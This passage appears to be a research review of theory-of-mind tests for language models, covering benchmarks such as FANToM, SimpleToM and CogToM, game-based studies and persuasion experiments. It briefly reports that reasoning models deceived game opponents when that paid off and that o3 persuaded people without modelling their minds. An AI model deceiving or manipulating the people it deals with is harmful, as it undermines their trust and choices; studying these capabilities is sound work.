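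The researchers wrote a simple rule-based model that chooses in this human-like way, and versions of it that ignored one or more of the things Jason might consider. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with the full model, which is evidence of coherence.

ContainerWorld is an easy test, however. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he does. That is true of four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so the human-like model predicts "box" in 85% of cases, and a rule that always answered "box" would score well. GPT-4o's answers matched that rule less closely than they matched the human-like model, so it must sometimes have predicted that Jason would go to the basket when he had a reason to.

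The second setting, MovieWorld, keeps the same logic but changes everything else. A visitor to a foreign film festival doesn't speak the local language and so can't easily ask what is showing. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the visitor can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. The early film corresponds to the box, the late one to the basket, and the wait to the walk. Someone who dislikes romance and believes that the early film is a romance and the late one an action film should wait, just as Jason should walk past the apples.

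GPT-4o's predictions in MovieWorld also matched the human-like model best, but less closely than before. The next closest match was a simpler model that included only desires and costs, not beliefs.

### Whether the answers carry over

If GPT-4o were applying one abstract theory, its answers in one world should predict its answers to the matching cases in the other. Muchovej and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. They calculated it for predictions of actions and for three tasks in which GPT-4o saw what the character did and had to infer the beliefs, the desires or both.

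| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs, given the desires and the action | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires, given the beliefs and the action | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, given the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for. It is about 23% for actions, 61% for beliefs and 3% for desires. GPT-4o may therefore have had something like a general way of inferring beliefs, as the researchers allow, but it had nothing similar for desires.

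The two worlds may not match as closely as their shared logic suggests. Walking 50 steps is a small effort, while waiting an extra 85 minutes might put off even a keen filmgoer. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that the change from effort to time explains the weaker agreement in MovieWorld. The correlation for actions also depends on how often the right answer is the same. If two sets of predictions nearly always favour the easy option, they can agree in most cases and still correlate poorly. The comparison was with rule-based models, so it is unclear how close to 1 the correlation would be for people's own answers.

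### Whether predictions and inferences fit together

Low correlations between the worlds might mean that GPT-4o had no theory of mind, or that it had several narrow ones, one for fruit and another for films, each working in its own setting. Muchovej and colleagues raise the second possibility and designed their third test to examine it by checking for consistency within each world.

They first used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause from how well each possible cause predicts what happened. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will go to the basket with a probability of 90% if he dislikes apples and 10% if he likes them, and that both are equally likely at the start. If Jason then goes to the basket, the probability that he dislikes apples should be:

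0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

When asked directly, a consistent system should give an answer near 90%. In both worlds, GPT-4o's direct answers were a poor match for the ones its own predictions implied. In an early version of the study, included in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), the MovieWorld correlations were 0.03 for beliefs, 0.57 for desires and 0.13 for the two together.

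A system might be consistent without following Bayes' rule, so they also used a more lenient check. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and tested whether it predicted the same action. In MovieWorld it did in 81.1% of cases for beliefs, 83.5% for desires and 88.9% for both together. The early version calls this agreement striking. The 2026 version counts it as a failure because it falls short of 100%, and concludes that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated.

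That conclusion seems too strong. Each case appears once with each of the two actions, so a system that ignored the action when inferring mental states would pass only half the time, and GPT-4o did much better than that. A perfect score may not be possible. If a visitor who likes both kinds of film waits for the late one, no belief explains the choice under the human-like model, since the early film would have suited the visitor just as well. Such cases make up a sixth of the belief questions, so if all of them count, even the human-like model could score at most about 83%.

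GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs and desires were therefore loosely connected to its predictions, but not in the way Bayes' rule requires. This weakly supports the idea of several narrow theories, although the near-zero correlation for beliefs counts against it. The results are still far from showing the single, general theory that Muchovej and colleagues were looking for.

All of these results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because they considered it the most advanced widely available model at the time. They expect other models to perform similarly because they think language models have trouble recovering causes from statistical patterns, but they tested no others. They accept that a larger model might develop a theory of mind, and they plan to release their method so that others can check.

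## Benchmarks built from conversations and everyday situations

Most stories in earlier tests are a few sentences long and concern a moved object or a mislabelled container. Everyday life involves more people, and they don't state who knows what. Researchers have therefore built larger benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) from group conversations and ordinary situations such as shopping. Some also include several questions about the same belief, so that a model gets less credit for one lucky answer.

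### FANToM: who heard what

In a written story, the narrator often reveals the answer, for example by explaining that Carlos doesn't know where the apple is because he didn't see someone move it. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead, so the reader has to work out what each person knows from who was present.

OpenAI's davinci-003 wrote the 256 conversations, which are small talk among people who join and leave as the subject changes. In one, Kailey leaves for coffee and returns after Linda, David and Sally have talked about Linda's golden retriever. The model is given the whole conversation, including the dog's breed, which Kailey doesn't know. The researchers ask six types of question about each such fact. The table shows how GPT-4 (June 2023) and people scored on them. The yes/no figures are F1 scores, which account for both wrong yeses and wrong noes, and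 the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | Form of answer | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think the dog is? | Free | 65.3 | – |
| The same question | Choice of two | 73.3 | 93.8 |
| Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? | List | 37.8 | 90.6 |
| Could David say? | Yes or no | 85.9 | – |
| The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | List | 36.4 | 90.6 |
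| Does Sally know this? | Yes or no | 90.3 | – |

Every question depends on who heard about the dog, yet GPT-4's scores range from 36 to 90. Questions that ask for a list are harder partly because the model must name everyone who knows and nobody else, while a guess at a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right.

Under the strict "All" score, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question in the set about a fact. The score leaves out the free-answer question, which people did not take. GPT-4 scored 12.3% and people scored 87.5%. People scored almost as high on complete sets as on their hardest types of question, so their mistakes mostly fell in the same few sets. GPT-4 often answered one question about Kailey correctly and another wrongly, which Kim and colleagues call illusory theory of mind.

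GPT-4's score changed a lot with the conditions. Asking it to think step by step raised the score to 26.6%, and giving it the whole conversation instead of the relevant part lowered it to 4.5%. When the researchers ran the same version again in October, it scored 4.1%. The human figure is also rough. It comes from 11 computer science students who answered 32 sets between them. They skipped the yes/no questions, which gave them fewer chances to make a mistake.

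### The 2026 rerun

In a 2026 rerun of FANToM, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 67.4% on the "All" score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored above 60%.

The comparison with 2023 is inexact. The rerun used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, replaced the original text-matching rules for grading answers, so some of the gain may come from fairer grading. If the newer models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's 26.6% is also a better baseline than its 12.3%, but the best score has still more than doubled.

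Nobody retested people, so the human score is still the 87.5% from 2023. Given sampling error alone, GPT-5.5's true score could be between about 60% and 74%, and the true human score between about 72% and 95%. People probably still do better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The newer models also did worse when they had to produce a list than when they chose from options, and they made opposite kinds of mistake. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterward. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard it. In another, GPT-5.5 left Cash off a list of people who knew something, although he was there when it came up. The model seemed to require an explicit statement that he had taken it in.

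Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina was not there when he described it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as reasonable.

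A sample conversation in the original paper has a similar oddity. Hazel leaves to look after her pet, and then Alec walks in and says he is back. Kim and colleagues had workers check the two-option belief questions and removed about 8.6% of the question sets as faulty. But under the "All" score, a model that answers every question correctly still fails the whole set if one answer in the key is wrong, so a few remaining errors could noticeably lower the highest possible score.

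### SimpleToM: knowing, predicting and judging

FANToM mostly tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, also test whether it can use that information. They wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, keeping only those that three human checkers all approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

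- Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She pays. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary cannot see into a closed can. The updated paper covers 21 models, including GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of them. Guessing would score 50% on every question.

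| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

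All seven models nearly always recognised that the character was unaware of the hidden fact, but they often predicted that the character would act on it anyway. They did even worse at judging whether the character's action was reasonable. Llama 3.1 405B was right only 10% of the time on this two-way question, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually called the behaviour unreasonable, as if the character had known what the reader knows.

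Newer models did not steadily close the gap. The last four models in the table all reason before they answer, but OpenAI's o1-preview did better than the newer o1 and GPT-5 on both of the later questions.

The low scores could also come from the wording of the question, since "reasonable" is a vague word. The researchers tried several other wordings with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and none of the scores rose above 30%. People who answered the same three questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent than the models, though the sample was small.

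Another weakness of the test is that the main character never knows the hidden fact, so the correct answers are always that the character doesn't know, will act normally and behaved reasonably. The test has nothing like a true-belief control, so a model that approved of every action would get full marks on the last question. Most of these models scored too low to have that habit, but some may instead have disapproved of anything that involved mould or cheating. A high score from a future model would need checking against stories in which Mary has seen the mould.

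### How much prompting and examples recover

Gu and colleagues also gave the models different kinds of help. In one condition, they showed the model its own earlier answer about what the character knew. In another, they told it to think carefully about what each person was aware of. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and judgements.

| Help given | GPT-4o, prediction | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prediction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
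|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| Think about each person's awareness | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and awareness prompt together | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

General prompts to reason helped only a little. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, without accounting for whether the neighbour could know it was there.

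The best prompts nearly closed the gap, so these models could do the reasoning when told which fact mattered. But Pi and colleagues' point that a model with a robust theory of mind should not need hints also applies here.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examined the same gap in three small open models. The researchers tested whether the models could not use characters' beliefs to predict behaviour, or could but did not. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in 28.9%. A reminder raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%. Adding a few steps of training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%. The researchers undid this training before each new test.

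Giving Llama the answered question as an example in the prompt, without any training, worked almost as well for prediction (66.0%), but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to apply beliefs in general, both scores should have risen. Saxena and colleagues also accept that answered examples may supply useful facts or reveal which kind of answer tends to be right. This matters because the right answers in the test always follow one pattern. The recovered points therefore don't all reflect an ability the model already had. It remains open whether the same gap exists in frontier models.

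The two studies also report different scores for the unaided Llama 3.1 8B. Gu and colleagues found that it judged 54.6% of the actions correctly, about twice Saxena and colleagues' figure. Gu and colleagues asked the model to reply with a letter, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The prompts and the exact copies of the model may also have differed, but such differences in testing can clearly change a score as much as some of the interventions did.

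### Uneven scores across 46 kinds of test

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, built a broader benchmark by adapting tests from across developmental psychology and adding some of their own. It has 8,513 items in Chinese and English, divided into 46 types of test. Each item describes a scene and asks a question with four options. They tested 22 models released from July 2023 onwards and asked every question five times with the options in different orders, so that a tendency to pick option A, for example, would not raise a model's score.

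Llama 2 models from 2023 scored about 45% to 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Most models got between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. On perception, which includes working out what someone else can see from where they are, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The human checkers agreed with one another on all of the perception items.

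Scores also varied within a single category. The models averaged about 95% on a test about people with several desires, but only about 60% on a test of whether someone finds a food yummy or yucky, which was adapted from research with infants. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a test about hidden emotions and 62% on one about whether a person who has seen something knows it, although children usually master the knowledge test first. Tong and colleagues suggest that the models have learned patterns in how people write about feelings but lack children's grounding in perception.

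That explanation fits the results, but the test conditions could account for some of the difference. The models had to answer immediately, which makes it hard to work through a spatial layout. GPT-5.1 could not write usable new items for the spatial test, so the researchers made them by changing the object names in five sets of examples. A model that misunderstood one layout might fail every copy of it.

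GPT-5.1 may also have had an advantage elsewhere, because it wrote most of the scenes and the researchers revised or threw out some of the items where its answers differed from those of the human checkers. This probably removed some errors in the answer key, but may also have removed questions GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

### Searching for hard stories and training on similar ones

CogToM's older tests are becoming too easy, with models averaging 90% to 100% on many of the questions. One response is to have a program look for harder stories, as Melanie Sclar and colleagues did in 2024 with ExploreToM. Their program combines simple events, such as a person leaving a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret, and tracks what each character has witnessed so that it can work out the correct answers. It searches for sequences of events that a chosen model is likely to get wrong, and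 a language model then turns them into more natural stories. Other researchers have since made a version in which the model must act.

Accuracy on the generated stories was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures show that failures were easy to find, including in models that did well on fixed tests. They do not estimate how often the models would fail on ordinary stories, because the search favours stories that models get wrong.

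Training a model on the same stories raised its accuracy by 27 points on ToMi, an older benchmark of Sally-Anne-style stories. The model may have learned to track beliefs better, or it may only have become used to this kind of story.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect with FANToM. Flan-T5 XL, a small Google model, scored 0.1% on the "All" measure before they trained it on some of the conversations. After training, it scored 53.7% on conversations about other topics, twice GPT-4's score with step-by-step reasoning. It matched people on the two-option belief questions, with 93.4%, but was still far behind them on complete sets. A model can therefore score much higher by learning how a benchmark's conversations and questions work, even if it has never seen the test items. FANToM has been public since 2023, so training on it or on similar material could account for some of GPT-5.5's improvement.

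### Scoring the beliefs as well as the answer

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) have models list what each character believes, and score both the list and the final answer. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly list that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should think Alice still believes it is in the box. A test that scored only the answer about where Bob will look would miss this mistake.

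The benchmark uses 895 short stories from an earlier collection and 22,343 reference statements about the facts of each story and the characters' beliefs. The researchers compare a model's list with the reference list using two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's statements that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the model found. They combine the two into an F1 score:

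F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if a model lists 20 statements and 15 of them match 15 of the 25 in the reference, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.67, or 67%.

Of the nine models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both the lists (61.6%) and the final answers (80.7%). Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B came second on the lists but last on the final answers, at 54.0%. Models generally found the facts of a story more easily than the characters' beliefs about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 78.5% on facts and 52.9% on first-order beliefs. In a second task, models labeled statements the researchers gave them and had particular trouble saying whether information was private, shared or public.

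Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. They may have reached the right answers by a shortcut, or they may have tracked the beliefs properly when answering and made a mistake when separately asked for a long list.

The list scores also depend heavily on other AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's wording matched them. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking hardly changed. GPT-5 agreed with human judges in about 88% of cases, compared with 76% for Llama. Replacing Claude's reference statements with ones by Mistral Large raised scores by 2 to 7 points and put Gemma ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

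Claude's lists scored only 72.9% against lists people wrote for 21 stories. A model may therefore lose points for listing a belief that a person would have included but Claude left out.

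## Tests in which the system must act on another mind

In most of the tests described so far, the model reads about people and answers questions about them, but doesn't have to act on the answers. A model may correctly say that a colleague hasn't heard about a cancelled meeting and still not tell the colleague, as a person normally would.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Psychologists can usually test prediction alone because people tend to act on their own predictions, but researchers can't assume that language models do the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act as agents, calls this problem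 the knowing-doing gap.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer and colleagues first had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, such as rock. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. In separate prompts, they asked the models to predict the opponent's next move.

They scored the models' play by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best possible play:

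regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) ÷ number of rounds

A player who always answers rock with paper has a regret of 0. A player who chooses at random wins as often as it loses, so its regret is 1. The table compares two open models from 2023 with a simple program that counts the opponent's moves and learns which replies earn points.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
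|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 nearly always predicted its opponent's next move correctly, but it played only slightly better than chance. In early trials, models chose the three moves about equally often. This is the standard advice for the game because no opponent can exploit it, but it misses most of the points available against someone who only plays rock.

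The simple program did best on every measure, though nobody would say that it understands its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and their definition requires only that a system adapt to others, not that it represent their minds. A functional test can show that a model has failed to use what it knows, but a pass does not establish that the model has a causal model of minds.

### Opponents who adapt

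Newer models play much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people and several models in two games against computer opponents, some of which reasoned about the player. They collected the model data between August and October 2025.

Researchers describe a player's reasoning by its level. Suppose Ben often plays rock out of habit, which is level 0. Anna notices and plays paper, which is level 1. If Ben expects paper and plays scissors, he is at level 2. To expect scissors and play rock, Anna must then reason at level 3. The best strategy is to reason exactly one level above the opponent, since going further can be as bad as not going far enough.

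In rock-paper-scissors, people played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, at levels 0, 1 and 2, while each copy of a model played only one opponent. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z because models tend to favour some of the usual names. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. Its average score per round also rose by about 0.06 points with each increase in the opponent's level, while people's fell by 0.03 and a DeepSeek chat model's fell by 0.23.

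Sohail and colleagues then estimated each player's level of reasoning from the moves. GPT-5 mostly reasoned one level above its opponent, against every opponent it faced. People clearly did so only against the level-0 opponent. However, players who more often reasoned at the right level did not score significantly higher, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's lead came from judging its opponent's level correctly.

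In the other game, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and the models always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a program that tracked their choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect their expectations. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not a significant difference. The choices of both best fit a strategy that accounts for how one's own moves change the opponent's expectations, although simulations of this strategy switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did.

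GPT-4.1 earned an average of 0.371 because it shirked in about 95% of rounds. Its average rose to 0.556 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the DeepSeek model also earned more this way, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so accurate prediction can't explain their gains. Having to make a prediction may have stopped them from making the same choice every time.

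The comparison with people favours the models because they saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would strengthen the comparison.

### Acting on what a teammate knows

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, used a game in which the model has a teammate, B, and two opponents. For example, B leaves the room after seeing someone put an apple in a bag. While B is away, an opponent moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The model then learns that B will have to say what is in the bag. It can tell a player something, ask a player something, or pass. Telling or asking takes away half a point, and a correct answer from B adds a point, so the model should tell B about the ball. If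 B has seen the swap, the model should pass.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning first, all the models older than GPT-5 scored at chance, but some later ones did as well as people at judging what others knew. When the models could reason first, even some older ones did well, and the best were nearly perfect. The ten human participants came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the game is clear and playable.

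In further tests, some of the more capable models identified a teammate's beliefs more reliably than they acted on them. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right answer 99.7% of the time when asked what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container. But when the models had to act without reasoning first, in a mix of true-belief and false-belief scenarios, they averaged only 64.3%, where always telling or always passing would score 50%. Their score rose to 97.4% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. Evidently they could follow the rules, but had trouble working out the beliefs and choosing an action in a single step.

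The gap is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. The 99.7% figure covers only false-belief cases, while a typical mistake in the game was telling teammates something they already knew. A model that tends to share information would do well in the false-belief cases and badly in the others.

Ackerman also tested whether the stories were too long for the models. Adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect on models that acted without reasoning, but making a player's beliefs change more often lowered their scores. This suggests these models were tracking beliefs to some extent. Models that reasoned first were also better at deceiving opponents when deception was to their advantage, though the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

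In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), several agents must work together in a simulated house. Each has private information, may be unable to enter some rooms, and can send only a few messages. For instance, if one agent puts a bowl on a table and another must confirm that it is there, the second agent needs to see the bowl or hear about it. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent what another one knows. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so failures were unlikely to result from trouble moving around or handling objects.

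They report that none of seven frontier models could reliably complete any task in the harder set, although the models answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly. To count as reliable, a model had to complete a task in all three attempts, whereas the 45% is an average over single attempts. The table gives the single-attempt averages for four of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
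|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

In the harder set, all four models answered questions correctly far more often than they completed tasks. In the standard set, both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both. The gap in the harder set may come partly from how Juneja and colleagues made the tasks. A program wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples, and 90% of the examples for the harder set were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This favours tasks that are hard to complete, but not necessarily ones with hard belief questions. The harder set therefore shows that the models still fail at some kinds of cooperation, but not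 how large the gap between answering and acting usually is.

### Arranging what characters see

These cooperative tests mostly require a model to respond to what others already know or believe. Planning theory of mind is the ability to use an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to choose actions that change them. It is harder to fake with a memorised answer because the model has to work backwards from the belief its actions are meant to produce.

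*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tests this without any conversation. Ben Slater and colleagues adapted the ExploreToM story generator so that the model controls the events. A model might have to make Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room while Olivia is really in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. One solution is to:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
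2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

If the model does the last two steps in the wrong order, Olivia sees the laptop being removed and the plan fails. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve beliefs about another character's beliefs. The researchers created 600 tasks by writing 120 sets of goals and placing each in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. In 440 of the tasks, at least one belief was false.

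For every task, they also wrote a story in which the desired beliefs came about and asked the models questions about it. A model passed this question-and-answer version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the results for the tasks with false beliefs.

| Participant | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 48% | 81% |
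| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 34% | 84% |

Of the four models, GPT-5 scored lowest on the questions but by far the highest when it had to act.

The matched versions also show whether a model failed the same tasks when answering and when acting. GPT-5 completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers did little to predict its actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training as an agent may have prepared it better for acting than for answering. Acting may also be easier in one respect, because the model can choose a simple way to produce a belief, whereas the questions require it to follow events arranged by someone else.

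GPT-5 outperformed people only on tasks with false beliefs. When all the beliefs were true, both succeeded almost nine times out of ten. The human scores came from 40 people who each did 15 tasks, with only one person attempting each task. Participants had to pass two practice tasks first, and they moved characters with a mouse because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. The models' scores on false-belief tasks varied more between settings than people's did, although the setting shouldn't affect the logic. The exceptions were two small Claude models, which failed nearly all of these tasks.

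The characters are also much simpler than real people. They go where the model sends them, never become suspicious and do nothing on their own. Human participants were told that characters believe only what they observe, and under that rule a careful planner can succeed without knowing much about people. Slater and colleagues accept that shortcuts could explain some of the results, and that little can be learned from the tasks about how models would handle desires, intentions or emotions.

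### Persuading a target whose mind is hidden

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, made models find out what someone thinks before trying to change it. A persuader talks to a target who must choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target does not know four of them.

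In a simple example of the game, the target likes safety, speed and trust equally, so each rise adds one point and each fall subtracts one. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Proposal | What the target knows | What the target is missing | Score at first | Score after the two useful facts | Score after all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
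| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Raises trust, no effect on speed | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the target prefers C. If the persuader reveals only that A raises speed and C lowers safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader reveals everything, the target switches to B. The persuader therefore cannot win by revealing nothing or everything. If the target disliked speed, revealing that A raises it would make A less appealing.

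The researchers compared two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the hidden condition, the persuader had to ask or work it out from the conversation.

Although there are three proposals, a persuader who reveals facts at random wins much less than a third of the time. Two of the nine facts help, two spoil the plan and five make no difference. If the persuader makes n random disclosures and may repeat itself, the chance of winning is:

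P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of then mentioning both helpful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues used a rough figure of 10% for the first experiment and 7.5% for the other two.

They ran three experiments with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, and humans as persuaders. In the first, the target was a bot that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when the facts gave it a reason to. In the second, people played the target and received a set of values to follow. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

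| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did very well when it was shown the bot's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it wasn't. Against people, it succeeded far more often than chance in both conditions. It also succeeded more often than human persuaders in all four comparisons with human targets, but the difference was statistically significant only when persuaders were shown the target's information and preferences.

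The conversations help explain the failure against the bot. In the hidden condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts. OpenAI's o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 argued for a proposal by saying it would speed up development and increase public trust, and only later learned that the bot disliked both.

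### Why influence and understanding came apart

When the targets were people with assigned values, o3 asked an average of less than one question every two games in the hidden condition, yet it persuaded about half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot, after hearing the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of the games. The bot would also have chosen the human persuaders' proposal in 2% of their games, though they persuaded their human targets in 34%. Most of the influence in these games therefore did not come from picking the right facts for the target, whether the persuader was a person or a model.

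Judged by the values they had received, the human targets never made a worse choice than the bot, and they made a better one in 19% of the games. Some proposals were better for both sides than the target's first choice. When two proposals were tied, the bot always kept its original choice, while a person could switch as a favour without losing anything. People may also have volunteered information that the bot would not have revealed.

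Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between situations and successful arguments, while people can also use a causal model of the target's mind. The results show that o3 can influence people without passing the strictest test of planning theory of mind, so a study that measured only how many people changed their minds could not show whether the persuader understood them.

The evidence that o3 has no such causal model is weaker. To win in the hidden condition, a persuader must find out what the target thinks, then work out which facts will change its choice. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about three times as often as people in the revealed condition, which required only the second step. It may know how beliefs and values lead to choices but be bad at deciding when to ask questions. Moore and colleagues also mention problems with planning over several steps, keeping track of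 information or talking to an unusually unhelpful partner. They also mention errors by the GPT-4o model that sorted persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures.

People succeeded in only 29% of hidden games against the bot, and slightly less often when they could see its mind. Many evidently found it hard to work out which facts to reveal even when they knew what the bot wanted. Their score was well above chance, which supports the claim that some people can plan in this way, but they may have used simpler strategies that also work better than revealing facts at random.

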